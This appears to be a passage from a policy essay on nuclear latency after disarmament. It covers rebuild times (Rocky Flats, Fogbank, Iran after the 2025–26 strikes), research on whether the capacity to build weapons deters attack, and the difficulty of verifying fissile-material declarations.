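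Politics inside a country can delay a bomb for years even if it has good scientists. In the 1960s President Nasser of Egypt gave his nuclear weapons programme little money, partly because its director was an ally of his chief rival. Elena Ceauşescu, the wife of Romania's president, oversaw its programme and chose scientists largely for their willingness to support her bid for a Nobel Prize in chemistry. Jacques Hymans, whose work Sagan discusses, argues that highly personal dictatorships generally take longer to build a bomb and fail more often. But North Korea fits his description and still built one. Saddam Hussein's Iraq was also corrupt and badly run, yet inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that it had been much closer to a weapon than the CIA had thought.

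A former nuclear power would have advantages over all these countries. It would know that its designs worked, it would probably have records and some experienced people, and its leaders would already know how to organise the work. Rebuilding would therefore probably take less time than a first programme took a country of similar wealth and determination. First programmes are less useful for judging how much skill a country loses after production stops.

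### What the United States had to relearn

The United States has restarted work on two parts of its weapons after a long break. It kept thousands of warheads and its main laboratories throughout, so it faced only part of the task that a disarmed country would. But it still had to recover skills it had once used routinely.

The Rocky Flats pit factory closed in 1989, in the middle of a production run for the W88 submarine warhead. According to Scheber (2025), President George H. W. Bush announced in 1991 that the plant would not reopen, and W88 production ended with about a third of the planned warheads complete. Production lines for warhead components stopped after more than forty years of continuous work.

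In 2003, fourteen years after production ended at Rocky Flats, Los Alamos made a new pit that met the requirements for the W88 warhead. The government approved the new pits for use in the stockpile in 2007, eighteen years after production ended. People sometimes cite the case as evidence that a country can forget how to make nuclear weapons.

Much of the delay had other causes. The Cold War was ending, the United States had more warheads than it wanted, and the Department of Energy did not formally assign pit production to Los Alamos until 1996. The laboratory then took about seven years to make an acceptable pit, in a building designed mainly for research. Approval took another four years, largely because the laboratory had to show, without an explosive test, that the new pits would perform as well as the old ones. A country afraid of losing a war would have decided sooner and might have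 accepted less proof.

Production faltered after 2007. Los Alamos made about thirty pits for the W88 and then stopped. In 2013 it suspended work in its plutonium building because of weaknesses in its procedures for preventing an accidental nuclear chain reaction, and it took several years to return to full operation. In October 2024 the government accepted the first new pit for another warhead, the W87-1. Congress has required the capacity to make 80 pits a year by 2030, but officials have said they will miss that date. A second factory, at Savannah River in South Carolina, is not due to begin production until the 2030s.

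Other parts of the weapons complex have also been slow to recover. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) notes that in 2009 a commission appointed by Congress called some American production facilities "genuinely decrepit". The institute reports significant progress since then, but expects that a responsive complex will not be complete until well in the future. The Center for Global Security Research's *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025) attributes the problem partly to governments' decisions after the Cold War, when they reshaped the complex to maintain existing warheads and did not renew it to design and produce new ones at scale. The center belongs to the Livermore weapons laboratory, which would gain from more investment, but its explanation fits the history of pit production.

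Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in another submarine warhead, the W76, is a better example of lost skill. The United States made it until the 1980s and needed more when it began to refurbish the W76 in the 2000s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of how to make it. Almost everyone with production experience had retired or left. The agency built a new plant, but its first attempts failed to produce acceptable material, which delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and cost tens of millions of dollars.

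Specialists at Los Alamos later worked out that the original staff had made good material without knowing everything that made it good, so even a complete record of the process as they understood it would have left something out. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge predicts this kind of difficulty. Still, the agency recovered the process within a few years, at a cost that was small compared with the weapons complex's budget.

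A disarmed country that needed a few bombs quickly would not necessarily have to reproduce a material like Fogbank, because it could choose a design that did without one. The agency wanted Fogbank because it was restoring an existing warhead and could not explode one to check a change, and it also worked on a substitute in case production failed. The Fogbank case shows that reproducing a sophisticated weapon exactly can depend on a few experienced people, but it is a poor guide to how long a simpler weapon would take to build.

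### Iran before and after the June 2025 strikes

Iran has never had nuclear weapons, but it is a useful case because intelligence agencies have estimated, both before and after heavy attacks on its nuclear facilities, how long it would take to build one. The estimates also show that breakout time, as the term is used for Iran, can be much shorter than the time needed to build a weapon.

In early 2025 Iran could have produced weapon-grade uranium within days, and enough for many weapons within a month, David Albright said in a discussion published by the Washington think tank he heads, the Institute for Science and International Security (2025). American intelligence agencies thought that Iran would need three to six months to produce the uranium and build a bomb, according to *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, a Reuters story published by Ynetnews in May 2026.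 Most of that time would have gone on building the weapon.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was less precise when he announced the first attacks on 13 June 2025, saying that Iran could produce nuclear weapons "in a very short time", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. The association found nothing from American or Israeli intelligence that suggested a significant recent change in Iran's thinking about building a weapon. The American agencies believed that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003 and had not restarted it. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* attributes the American and Israeli governments' different views to doctrine, assumptions and tolerance for risk, since they relied on shared intelligence before the strikes.

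INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, judged that the Israeli and American strikes that month had probably destroyed about 15,000 working centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant and left it completely inoperable. The underground plant at Fordow also appeared seriously damaged. Yet American intelligence raised its estimate only to between nine months and a year. The attacks had added between three and nine months, depending on which ends of the two ranges one compares.

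The attacks did not delay Iran more partly because it had already done most of the enrichment work. It had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons with some further enrichment, and the strikes do not seem to have destroyed it. Iran would therefore need only a small part of its lost capacity to finish enriching this uranium. If it had lost the stockpile as well, it would have had to repeat years of enrichment with new centrifuges.

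The United States and Israel attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026, but two months later the American estimate had not changed. The new American attacks had mainly hit conventional forces, and few important nuclear targets remained that bombs could reach. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Reuters that as far as anyone knew Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably deep underground. Reuters inferred that a much longer delay might require destroying or removing the material.

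By August the stockpile estimate had changed little. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an assessment by Albright's institute that between 265 and 287 kilograms may lie buried at Isfahan, with up to 80 at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. The material is in containers about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without large vehicles if it could get into the tunnels. The Jerusalem Post's October opinion article *Israel, Iran, and nuclear weapons* also found no sign in later American assessments that the time Iran would need to build a weapon had increased significantly.

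Albright's institute is more confident that the attacks have set Iran back. Vilches Arguello (2026), in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, reports the institute's view that the attacks caused a major setback to Iran's ability to turn uranium into a weapon by destroying facilities and killing important staff. Albright told Reuters (2026) that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thought the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as designed.

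The two views are partly compatible. A state can have a bomb within a year and still doubt whether it will explode properly, and the intelligence estimate, as reported, does not cover how reliable the weapon would be. The institute's argument should also be stronger if the steps that turn uranium into a weapon are now the slowest part of the programme. But it has not been possible to check how many skilled people Iran has left.

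Nobody can check much else about Iran's program either. Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) calls the effect of the strikes on enrichment unclear, because inspectors left in June 2025 and have not returned to the bombed sites. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* describes a confidential IAEA report in which the agency said it did not know the exact location of one Iranian enrichment plant, or whether it contained nuclear material. An estimate of nine months to a year would be wrong if that plant were in working order.

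All these figures assume Iran could work without interruption. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that damage to Iran's air defences had reduced the danger because Iran could no longer protect its nuclear sites during a rush for a bomb. A disarmed great power would be harder to bomb than Iran, but its rivals might also try to stop it from rebuilding.

### How far a war would shorten the work

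Peacetime delays have several causes, and a frightened government could remove some of them much faster than others. Delays caused by low priority would disappear first. The United States made its first acceptable new pit fourteen years after Rocky Flats closed, but it did not formally decide where to make pits until seven of those years had passed. A government that believed its survival was at stake could make that decision in days.

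Funding would come almost as quickly. A government can pay builders to work at night and order the same equipment from several suppliers. It can also fund several approaches to the same problem, so that one failure does not hold up the programme. The Manhattan Project did this on a huge scale. But new machinists need time to learn however high their wages are, and staff cannot practise in a factory until it is built.

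Safety and certification rules cause considerable delay, as plans for resuming nuclear tests show. The Department of Energy thought it could hold a quick test within six to ten months, but that test would show little more than that a bomb explodes. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in US Peace Council's *The experts respond to Trump’s proposal*, estimated that a fully instrumented test would take 24 to 36 months and a test to develop a new warhead about 60 months.

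Waiving safety rules can itself cause delays. A serious accident in a plutonium building could contaminate the only working production line or kill people the programme could not replace. Los Alamos lost several years of production because managers stopped work to correct safety problems, even though no accident had occurred. In wartime they would probably have kept working, and they might have avoided an accident.

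The delay caused by lost skill is the hardest for a government to shorten by order. It could recall retired specialists to train younger staff on the job, if enough were still alive and fit to work. It could also settle for a cruder weapon, which would require less of the lost skill and take less time than reproducing a modern warhead. To rebuild an arsenal of modern missile warheads, it would have to recover most of that skill.

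Harney's schedules give a rough idea of how much time urgency could save. A crash programme would take 260 weeks instead of 338, which is about a year and a half, or 23 per cent, less. The saving is modest because many of the 196 tasks have to wait for others, and because even the crash schedule includes careful American procedures. The Manhattan Project was faster than Harney's crash programme even though it had to invent the technology, but it had the resources of the world's largest economy and production sites that no enemy could bomb.

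A rich former nuclear power that had kept fissile material and a suitable workshop could plausibly make a few simple weapons within a year in wartime. If it had also kept pits, it might need only weeks or months. Without fissile material, it would probably need several years, because it would first have to build and run plants to produce the material, and an enemy might attack them. Treaty negotiators would badly overestimate the delay in all three cases if they based their estimates on the eighteen years the United States took to replace Rocky Flats.

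## Does capacity without weapons deter?

In March 1977 Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav general, warned other countries that Yugoslavia would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. The threat had some basis, because Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing plant near Belgrade. Nobody attacked, but perhaps nobody had been planning to. That uncertainty is the basic difficulty in finding out whether latency deters.

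The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann has collected most of the evidence. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024) describes three ways in which a state without nuclear weapons might deter an attack. It can threaten to acquire them, which its enemies would dislike even if it never used them. Fuhrmann calls this deterrence by proliferation. It can threaten to build a bomb during a war and use it, which he calls deterrence by delayed attack and which is close to what Schell had in mind. Or it can leave its enemies unsure whether it already has a bomb.

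Latency could also help a government extract concessions from an ally or a rival, and it could provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent. A study that finds one of these effects does not rule out the others, because the same enrichment plant may make one neighbour cautious and lead another to bomb it.

### Are latent states attacked less often?

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, identified latent states by looking for plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. They searched public sources on the 69 countries that had built a research reactor and counted a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. They found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Only ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons.

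They then added latency to an existing statistical model of military disputes between 1945 and 2000. Each observation was one country's opportunity to threaten or attack another in a particular year. A country without nuclear weapons counted as latent if it had at least one operating plant. With the other variables held at their averages, latency reduced the chance of being the target of a dispute by nearly 40 per cent. The result held when they controlled for whether the target was trying to build a bomb.

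Most pairs of countries have no military dispute in a given year, so the 40 per cent fall was from an already small risk. The countries compared also differ in many other ways. The model controls for some of these differences but may omit others that made latent states safer. Fuhrmann and Tkach called their findings "far from definitive".

In a working paper with the same title as the later chapter, Fuhrmann (2018) dealt with part of this problem by comparing countries before and after they became latent, using data on 170 countries from 1946 to 2010. Becoming latent reduced a country's yearly chance of being the target of a violent dispute by 3.32 percentage points, or about one fewer year with such a dispute in every thirty. It had no effect on disputes without violence. Nuclear technology that could not produce bomb material gave no similar protection. Prosperous countries often build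 research reactors, so if prosperity explained why attackers stayed away, the reactors should have seemed to protect them too.

Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested several measures of latency against a range of military and bargaining outcomes, and found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They applied this to Iran, whose 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers let it keep some enrichment. They expected Iran's remaining latency to hurt its economy and security more than it helped them, and thought critics of the agreement need not fear that this latency would increase Iran's influence or its ability to deter others.

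Two teams using similar ideas of latency disagree about whether it deters. Fuhrmann now thinks both asked too simple a question, because studies of this kind, including his own with Tkach, looked for an average effect and did not identify the conditions under which latency might deter.

Latency may also affect how the state that has it behaves. Fuhrmann and Tkach first found that latent states were 77 per cent more likely to start disputes, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for active weapons programmes. A newer study, *When personalism matters* (2024), attributes such mixed results to differences in who governs, finding that latent states under personal dictatorships are more likely to start conflicts than those under other kinds of government. Schell's agreement would give every major power a regulated ability to rebuild, including any ruled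 by a personal dictator.

### The promise behind the threat

A threat to build a bomb if attacked includes a promise not to build one otherwise. An enemy that thinks the bomb is coming anyway gains nothing by holding back, and may prefer to attack before the bomb is built. Fuhrmann therefore divides latent states by their intentions. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025), he calls a programme unrestrained when leaders have decided to build the bomb, have made it a high priority with broad domestic support and do not intend to turn back. Leaders of a restrained programme can still have some interest in building one.

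In a talk on his book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) described how he tested whether restraint makes a difference. He used votes at the United Nations to measure how closely pairs of rival states agreed on foreign policy between 1946 and 2010. He then compared the change in agreement after one rival acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant with the change over the same period in comparable pairs. This method, called difference-in-differences, helps avoid mistaking a general warming of world politics for an effect of latency.

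The rivals' policies became 8 to 12 per cent more similar when the newly latent state had a restrained programme, and the improvement lasted at least six years. They became 10 to 32 per cent less similar when the programme was unrestrained. Fuhrmann also found that latent states with restrained programmes had fewer international crises and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Latent states with unrestrained programmes deterred conflict less reliably and faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

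The voting results are weaker evidence for Schell's argument than the results on crises. A government can vote with a rival more often because trade has grown or its own leaders have changed, without being any less willing to invade. Better relations may be a cause of nuclear restraint as well as an effect, because a government whose quarrel with its neighbour is fading has less need of a bomb. The end of the nuclear rivalry between Argentina and Brazil may be an example.

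Even by Fuhrmann's account, the benefits of latency may be small, and states do not get them consistently. He expects latency to help only when a vital interest is at stake, because building a bomb is so costly and irreversible that nobody will believe a threat to do it over something minor. For example, Japan could hardly have made a credible threat to build a bomb when Russian military aircraft briefly entered its airspace in January 2006.

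### What a threat to arm can buy

Deterrence means trying to get an opponent to leave things as they are. Political scientists use the term compellence for trying to get an opponent to do something, such as lift sanctions or send troops. Volpe (2017) argued in *Atomic Leverage* that a state using latency for compellence does best with a moderate amount, and he developed the argument in a 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*.

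A government that threatens to build a bomb to win concessions must convince the other side that it will build one if refused and stop if it gets them. Better technology makes the threat more believable but the promise to stop less so. A country with only a research reactor is too far from a bomb to make a credible threat. A country that can produce fissile material and turn it into a weapon has trouble persuading others that it will stop, because they come to see the bomb as inevitable. In a 2023 book, Volpe calls the range between these two levels of capability a "sweet spot" and tests the idea on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran.

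North Korea did obtain a bargain in 1994, when it agreed to freeze its plutonium production and the United States promised it two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil. The agreement collapsed less than a decade later, and North Korea tested a weapon in 2006. Governments asked to pay for another state's restraint have good reason to take this history into account.

South Korea had less success in the 1970s, when it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The plant was meant for civilian use but would have brought South Korea closer to a bomb. The American ambassador wanted to warn Seoul that its whole security and political relationship with the United States was at stake, and South Korea gave up the purchase. When a state depends on a protector, the protector may use that dependence to make it stop pursuing the capacity to build a bomb.

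Fuhrmann disagrees with Volpe about how close to a bomb a state should be, because he thinks being closer makes deterrence work better. They disagree partly because deterring an invasion and extracting concessions are different tasks. An enemy deciding whether to invade may be deterred by a short rebuild time even if it doesn't trust the defender's promises. A government asked for money or concessions has to rely on the latent state's promises for years afterwards. Both agree that a latent state does better if it can reassure others.

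Japan's experience in 2006 is often cited as an example of latency influencing an ally. When Condoleezza Rice went to Tokyo after North Korea's first nuclear test, senior figures in Japan's ruling party were calling for a debate about nuclear weapons. Japan had a large nuclear industry, and in 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated that it could build at least a crude device within a year. This may well have added urgency to Rice's visit. But she also went to Seoul on the same trip, and South Korea had done only laboratory-scale enrichment and reprocessing. The United States would probably have reassured both allies after a North Korean test even if neither could have built a bomb, and the reassurance Japan received was mainly verbal.

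Japan has also used its latency as leverage against rivals, and American officials have sometimes done so on its behalf. As vice president, Joe Biden told Xi Jinping that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if China did not help restrain North Korea. Former Japanese defence ministers have described the country's nuclear capacity as a deterrent. None of this stopped North Korea from testing and enlarging its arsenal. Fuhrmann argues that a threat to arm has little effect on a state whose main fear is a third country, and North Korea was more worried about the United States than about Japan or South Korea.

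Japan has not changed its policy of doing without nuclear weapons, although in December 2025 an official in the prime minister's office told reporters that the country should have them. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work* (Fuhrmann, August 2026) still listed Japan, Germany and the Netherlands among the countries best placed to benefit from latency. All three can make fissile material, and few people, if any, believe they are secretly building bombs.

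South Korea has been more open about considering the bomb. Polls regularly find that about seven in ten South Koreans would support building one. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that the country might have to build its own weapons if the North Korean threat grew. Three months later the United States agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning and to send a nuclear-armed submarine to visit, and Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT. This looks like the exchange Volpe describes, in which an ally raises the possibility of a bomb and accepts something else instead. The United States was also responding to a long series of North Korean missile tests, so Yoon's remark was at most part of the reason for the agreement.

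In November 2025 the Trump administration approved South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines and said it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Fuhrmann had written that April that South Korea was less well placed than Japan because it had no large enrichment or reprocessing plants. If the two governments carry out the plan, South Korea will gain this capacity with the agreement of the United States, which blocked it fifty years ago.

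Such threats work only on a government that objects to the spread of nuclear weapons. President Trump has at times said that Japan might have its own. If the United States came to welcome its allies having nuclear weapons, they would lose this influence over it, though they might still use latency to deter China or North Korea.

### India and Pakistan before 1998

India and Pakistan came closest to the situation Schell imagined, in which two hostile neighbours could each produce nuclear weapons quickly but neither openly possessed any. India had exploded a device in 1974, and Pakistan had learned to enrich uranium by the mid-1980s. Neither declared itself a nuclear power until both tested weapons in May 1998.

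In the spring of 1990, an uprising in Indian-controlled Kashmir led to a serious crisis between India and Pakistan. Both countries moved troops, and the United States sent Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, to calm the two governments. The political scientist Devin Hagerty argued in a 1995 article that nuclear deterrence helped keep the peace. In his account, the possibility of nuclear use deterred both governments without the need for declared arsenals or explicit threats. Neither could be sure of destroying the other's nuclear capability in a first strike, and each knew that a war might end with a nuclear attack on its cities.

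Other explanations are possible. American officials who served in the region during the crisis later doubted that either government had intended to go to war, in which case there was little to deter. Gates's visit may also have helped. Nobody outside the two governments could say exactly how close each side was to a usable bomb. If Pakistan already had weapons it could assemble within hours, the crisis is better evidence about small secret arsenals than about factories that could build weapons.

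In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent troops across the dividing line in Kashmir near Kargil, and India fought to expel them. Finished weapons did not prevent this limited war, so it would be unfair to expect latent ones to prevent one. The two countries have fought no war on the scale of 1971 since either of them came close to having a bomb, whether or not their weapons were assembled.

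Pakistan feared an Indian strike on its enrichment plant for much of the 1980s. At the end of 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January. The agreement could not have stopped a government determined to attack, but it shows that bitter rivals can negotiate about one of the dangers latency creates.

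### Iraq and Iran

A latent state has to survive until it can carry out its threat. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein started a crash programme to make a crude bomb by the following April. The American-led coalition began its ground attack on 24 February and freed Kuwait in four days. Its commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, had worried that Iraq might already have a bomb, and Iraq's drive to get one troubled Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but the offensive went ahead. Even if the programme was on schedule, the war ended several weeks before it could have produced a bomb.

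Iraq had also been attacked preventively in 1981, when Israel bombed its reactor at Osirak. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants. Fuhrmann argued in his 2024 chapter that enrichment and reprocessing plants make such attacks less attractive. A country with these plants usually has many sites spread over its territory, it can hide or move equipment, and its scientists can rebuild what an attacker destroys. Attackers also fear spreading radioactive material once plants are operating.

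Iran had most of these advantages. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said in 2005 that once Iran had mastered the nuclear fuel cycle, "to dare to attack Iran would be foolhardy". No government openly bombed Iran's nuclear plants for almost twenty years after that, although Israel and the United States used sabotage, and Iran blamed Israel for killing several of its scientists. In his working paper, Fuhrmann used Iran's experience between 2002 and 2015 to illustrate his statistical findings on deterrence.

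In April 2025 Fuhrmann judged that Iran was technically well placed for latent deterrence but had a serious problem, because some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build a bomb. He thought Iran might still deter an attack if it convinced its enemies that enough of its programme would survive for it to race to a bomb afterwards. Israel attacked two months later, and the United States joined in. Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium seems to have survived, as Fuhrmann had suggested it might, but the prospect of its survival did not deter either country.

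Iran's latency was greater than ever when Israel attacked it in June 2025. If latency had been the main thing protecting Iran, an attack should have been less likely then than in 2005 or 2015. But Iran had lost other protection in 2024, when Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran had relied on to threaten Israeli cities, and damaged Iran's air defences. Missiles, allies and air defences had therefore probably provided some of the protection that Iranian officials attributed to enrichment.

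The attack was also partly a response to Iran's latency. Israel's government said it acted because of the nuclear programme, and the targets included the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Fuhrmann's theory can explain this, because it predicts that a latent state will be in danger when others doubt its restraint. But American intelligence agencies did not think Iran had restarted its weapons programme, so its nuclear programme was arguably restrained by Fuhrmann's definition. Iran's enemies acted on what they feared it would do, and a government has much less control over such fears than over its own programme. Restraint is therefore less dependable protection than the statistics suggest.

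Volpe's argument fits Iran's case rather well. By enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what power reactors need, Iran shortened the time it would need to build a bomb and made its promises harder to believe.

Iran could not carry out a threat to arm quickly. It fired missiles at Israel and stopped inspectors from returning to the bombed sites, but there is no sign that it had built a weapon by October 2026. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. This time they mostly hit conventional forces, so the nuclear programme may not have been the main reason, but Iran's surviving uranium again did not deter them. Mehta and Whitlark's warning that latency would harm Iran's security looks more accurate in 2026 than it did in 2017, although they wrote when the 2015 agreement still limited Iran's programme.

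Iran was a weak test of deterrence in one respect, because its attackers were much stronger and both had nuclear weapons. They had little to fear from a few crude bombs that Iran might build a year later. Two disarmed great powers would be more evenly matched.

### What would carry over to a disarmed world

The reasons states acquire enrichment plants can bias estimates of how well latency deters attack, in either direction. If countries seek latency because they expect to be attacked, latent states will face more attacks than others, and latency will seem less useful than it is. But many latent states are rich and have powerful friends, which would make latency seem more useful than it is. Comparing a country with itself before and after it builds a plant accounts for fixed differences between countries, but not for anything else that changes at the same time, such as a new alliance or government.

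Preventive attacks create a further problem for studies of latency because they can stop a country from ever becoming latent. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria that Israeli officials believed was all of Syria's weapons-related capacity. If Syria had no enrichment or reprocessing plant then, a study that measures latency by those plants would count this as an attack on a state without latency, although Israel attacked because of what the reactor might lead to. Such studies can therefore understate how often the pursuit of latency provokes violence.

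All the evidence also comes from a world in which other states have nuclear weapons. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are all under American nuclear protection, so it is hard to know how much of their safety they owe to their plants. Fuhrmann suggested in 2018 that his results made the case for latent deterrence in a disarmed world stronger than critics allowed. In 2024 he was more cautious, writing that such a hypothetical world is extremely difficult to test and that people must judge it mainly by logic.

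The sizes of these effects should not carry over to a disarmed world. The 3.32-point estimate comes from a sample of countries like Spain and Yugoslavia and cannot be applied to a disarmed Russia. The bargaining results cannot be applied either, since most of them concern allies asking the United States for protection or rivals asking it for concessions. In a disarmed world, the United States would have no arsenal to reassure Japan with. It might also treat a threat to build the first bomb as an emergency that justified an attack, whereas today it can treat the same threat as an awkward request.

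Some obstacles to latent deterrence would be smaller after abolition. Michael Quinlan, a British defence official and strategist, doubted that leaders would look far enough ahead to be deterred by weapons that did not yet exist. Fuhrmann observes that this depends on whether others are already thinking about a country's potential to build them. In the early 1980s Belgium could perhaps have built a bomb as quickly as Argentina, but only Argentina was working on fissile material at the time, and only Argentina caused alarm. After abolition, everyone would already know that Russia and the United States could rearm. The two countries would also be much closer to an arsenal than almost any state in the statistics, particularly if they had kept their pits.

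Reassurance should also matter in a disarmed world, because its importance depends on how threats work and not on who has an arsenal. This is a problem for Schell, because a disarmed state with trained crews, stored pits and regular rearmament drills would resemble what Fuhrmann calls an unrestrained programme, even if its government sincerely meant to stay disarmed. Inspectors could help by confirming that the preparations had not gone beyond what the treaty allowed, but Iran's recent history suggests that a frightened rival may attack anyway.

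Preventive attack is also the danger that would change least if nuclear weapons disappeared. Israel and the United States used conventional bombs to destroy nuclear plants in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and disarmed states would still have conventional bombs. Governments would have more reason to hesitate before attacking a great power's plants, because the attack would probably start a major war, which nobody expected from Syria in 2007. But they would also have more to fear from waiting, because the first state to finish a bomb would be the only one with nuclear weapons.

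## Could a restart be detected and answered in time?

Finding a secret weapons programme does not stop it. Other governments have to agree that a country has broken the treaty, and their response has to take effect before the country has a usable weapon. An abolition treaty can therefore defeat a restart only if

*d* + *a* + *r* < *v*

where *d* is the time it takes to detect the violation, *a* the time governments need to agree that it has happened, *r* the time their response needs to take effect, and *v* the violator's rebuild time.

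Suppose a disarmed country has no fissile material and needs 24 months to make a weapon. Inspectors find its secret enrichment plant after eight months. Governments spend four months testing samples and hearing the country's explanation, and sanctions or bombing shut the plant six months later. Detection and response therefore take 18 months, six fewer than the country needs. If the country had kept its old pits and needed only three months, it would have a weapon before the inspectors noticed anything, and the same response would come 15 months too late.

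The IAEA plans its inspections around a similar comparison. Fetter (1996) explains in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because a country might need about that long to turn it into a weapon component. Its goal is three months for used reactor fuel and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. Fetter thought that inspectors in former nuclear powers would need to detect a diversion of separated material in a week or less, since those countries' specialists could make the component in days. He doubted that inspectors could do this at large reprocessing plants with reasonable effort.

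These targets are for material that inspectors already know about. A violator could also build a secret plant or use undeclared material or weapons, and no inspection schedule can give warning of a weapon that is already finished.

### Material missing from the books

An abolition treaty would probably require each nuclear power to declare how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it had ever made and what had become of it. Inspectors comparing the amount made with the amount accounted for would certainly find a gap, because no government knows exactly how much it made.

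In 1996 the US Department of Energy estimated that the United States had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium since the 1940s. The country had 99.5 tonnes in stock, and the department attributed another 9.1 tonnes to nuclear tests, waste, radioactive decay and other losses. That left 2.8 tonnes unaccounted for, enough for 700 weapons at four kilograms each. Fetter reports no evidence that any of it was lost or stolen. Most or all of the gap probably came from fifty years of small errors at a dozen sites.

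Operators can weigh a finished piece of plutonium very accurately, but not the powder that lines pipes and ventilation ducts or the traces dissolved in liquid waste. The United States did not measure how much highly enriched uranium went into its waste. Soviet plant managers worked to annual quotas, so they may have understated their output in good years and kept the surplus for bad ones. Other records may be missing, and a government could forge new ones.

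Scientists can check some records against physical evidence. Running a reactor changes the isotopes in its permanent parts, such as the graphite around the fuel, so scientists can sample these parts to estimate how much plutonium the reactor made in its lifetime. This estimate does not depend on the operator's honesty, but it could be wrong by about 10 per cent, and scientists cannot make it if the owner has already demolished the reactor.

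Fetter expected an error of at least several per cent even if the records were complete. He estimated that Russia's military stock in the mid-1990s was enough for about 100,000 simple fission weapons, so a 5 per cent error would be enough for 5,000. The same percentage error would be enough for about 100 weapons for Britain, France or China, and about five for Israel or India. Russia's later conversion of known weapons uranium into reactor fuel did little to reduce this uncertainty, which is about how much it once produced.

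In *Freezer Burn, Part I*, a reply to Schelling, Bollfrass (2009) argues that only the United States and Russia could hide many bombs in this way, and that inspectors would almost certainly catch most of the others. Fetter's figures make this doubtful for Britain, France and China, since even a fraction of 100 weapons would be a formidable arsenal if nobody else had any.

### Who would tell?

Schelling thought he could hide a bomb's worth of plutonium in his freezer, and that a government could hide it at the bottom of a well, where the water would block its radiation. He believed the only reason to doubt that such a scheme would succeed was the fear of a whistle-blower. Kahn rejected total disarmament largely because of such hidden stocks.

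One reply is that a government hiding bomb material would want guards to keep out thieves and specialists who practised turning the material into weapons, and inspectors might notice either group. This is a good reason to doubt that a large reserve of raw plutonium could stay hidden, but a weaker one for a few finished bombs, which need much less attention. Fetter points out that several would fit in a delivery truck and that any warehouse or basement could hold them. A small trained group could examine them from time to time and, depending on the design, replace some parts every twenty or thirty years. The government could tell inspectors that the missing warheads had sunk with a submarine or that it had used them in tests.

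Inspectors could demand to visit a suspicious building at short notice, but they would need to know which building to visit. If they chose wrongly several times, the cheating state could claim it was being unfairly targeted.

They would therefore depend heavily on insiders reporting violations. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, whom Fetter cites, wanted citizens to do this. A treaty could make such reports a legal duty in every country and forbid governments to punish the people who made them. Insiders have leaked secret weapons work before, but without that protection. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona plant, gave a British newspaper photographs of the weapons work there. Israeli agents kidnapped him, and he spent eighteen years in prison.

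Open societies should leak more secrets than closed ones, but the record is mixed. Senior officials defected from both Iraq and North Korea, while the United States has kept some important secrets for a very long time. Neighbours would also have less reason to fear a country whose citizens felt safe reporting a hidden bomb.

If years pass with no report of a hidden cache, other governments will probably become more confident that none exists, though perhaps without good reason. Suppose they start by putting the chance that a country has one at 50 per cent. If a real cache had a 1 per cent chance of being discovered each year, ten years without a discovery should lower their estimate only to 47 per cent. If the chance were 20 per cent a year, the estimate should fall to about 10 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for Russia or China.

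Bollfrass endorses Fetter's main remedy, that the nuclear powers exchange detailed declarations long before they disarm. A government with thousands of warheads and no plan to give them up has little reason to lie about how many it has. Inspectors could then spend years checking its figures against the warheads themselves and old satellite photographs before security depended on accounting for the last few dozen warheads.

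### What South Africa could prove

South Africa dismantled its six bombs in secret, starting in July 1990, and joined the NPT a year later. President F. W. de Klerk first disclosed them in March 1993. His government then gave the IAEA a history of the programme and a list of the people who had worked on it, and let inspectors interview them and visit any relevant site. The inspectors confirmed that the uranium from six bombs was in monitored storage and that the other components were no longer usable.

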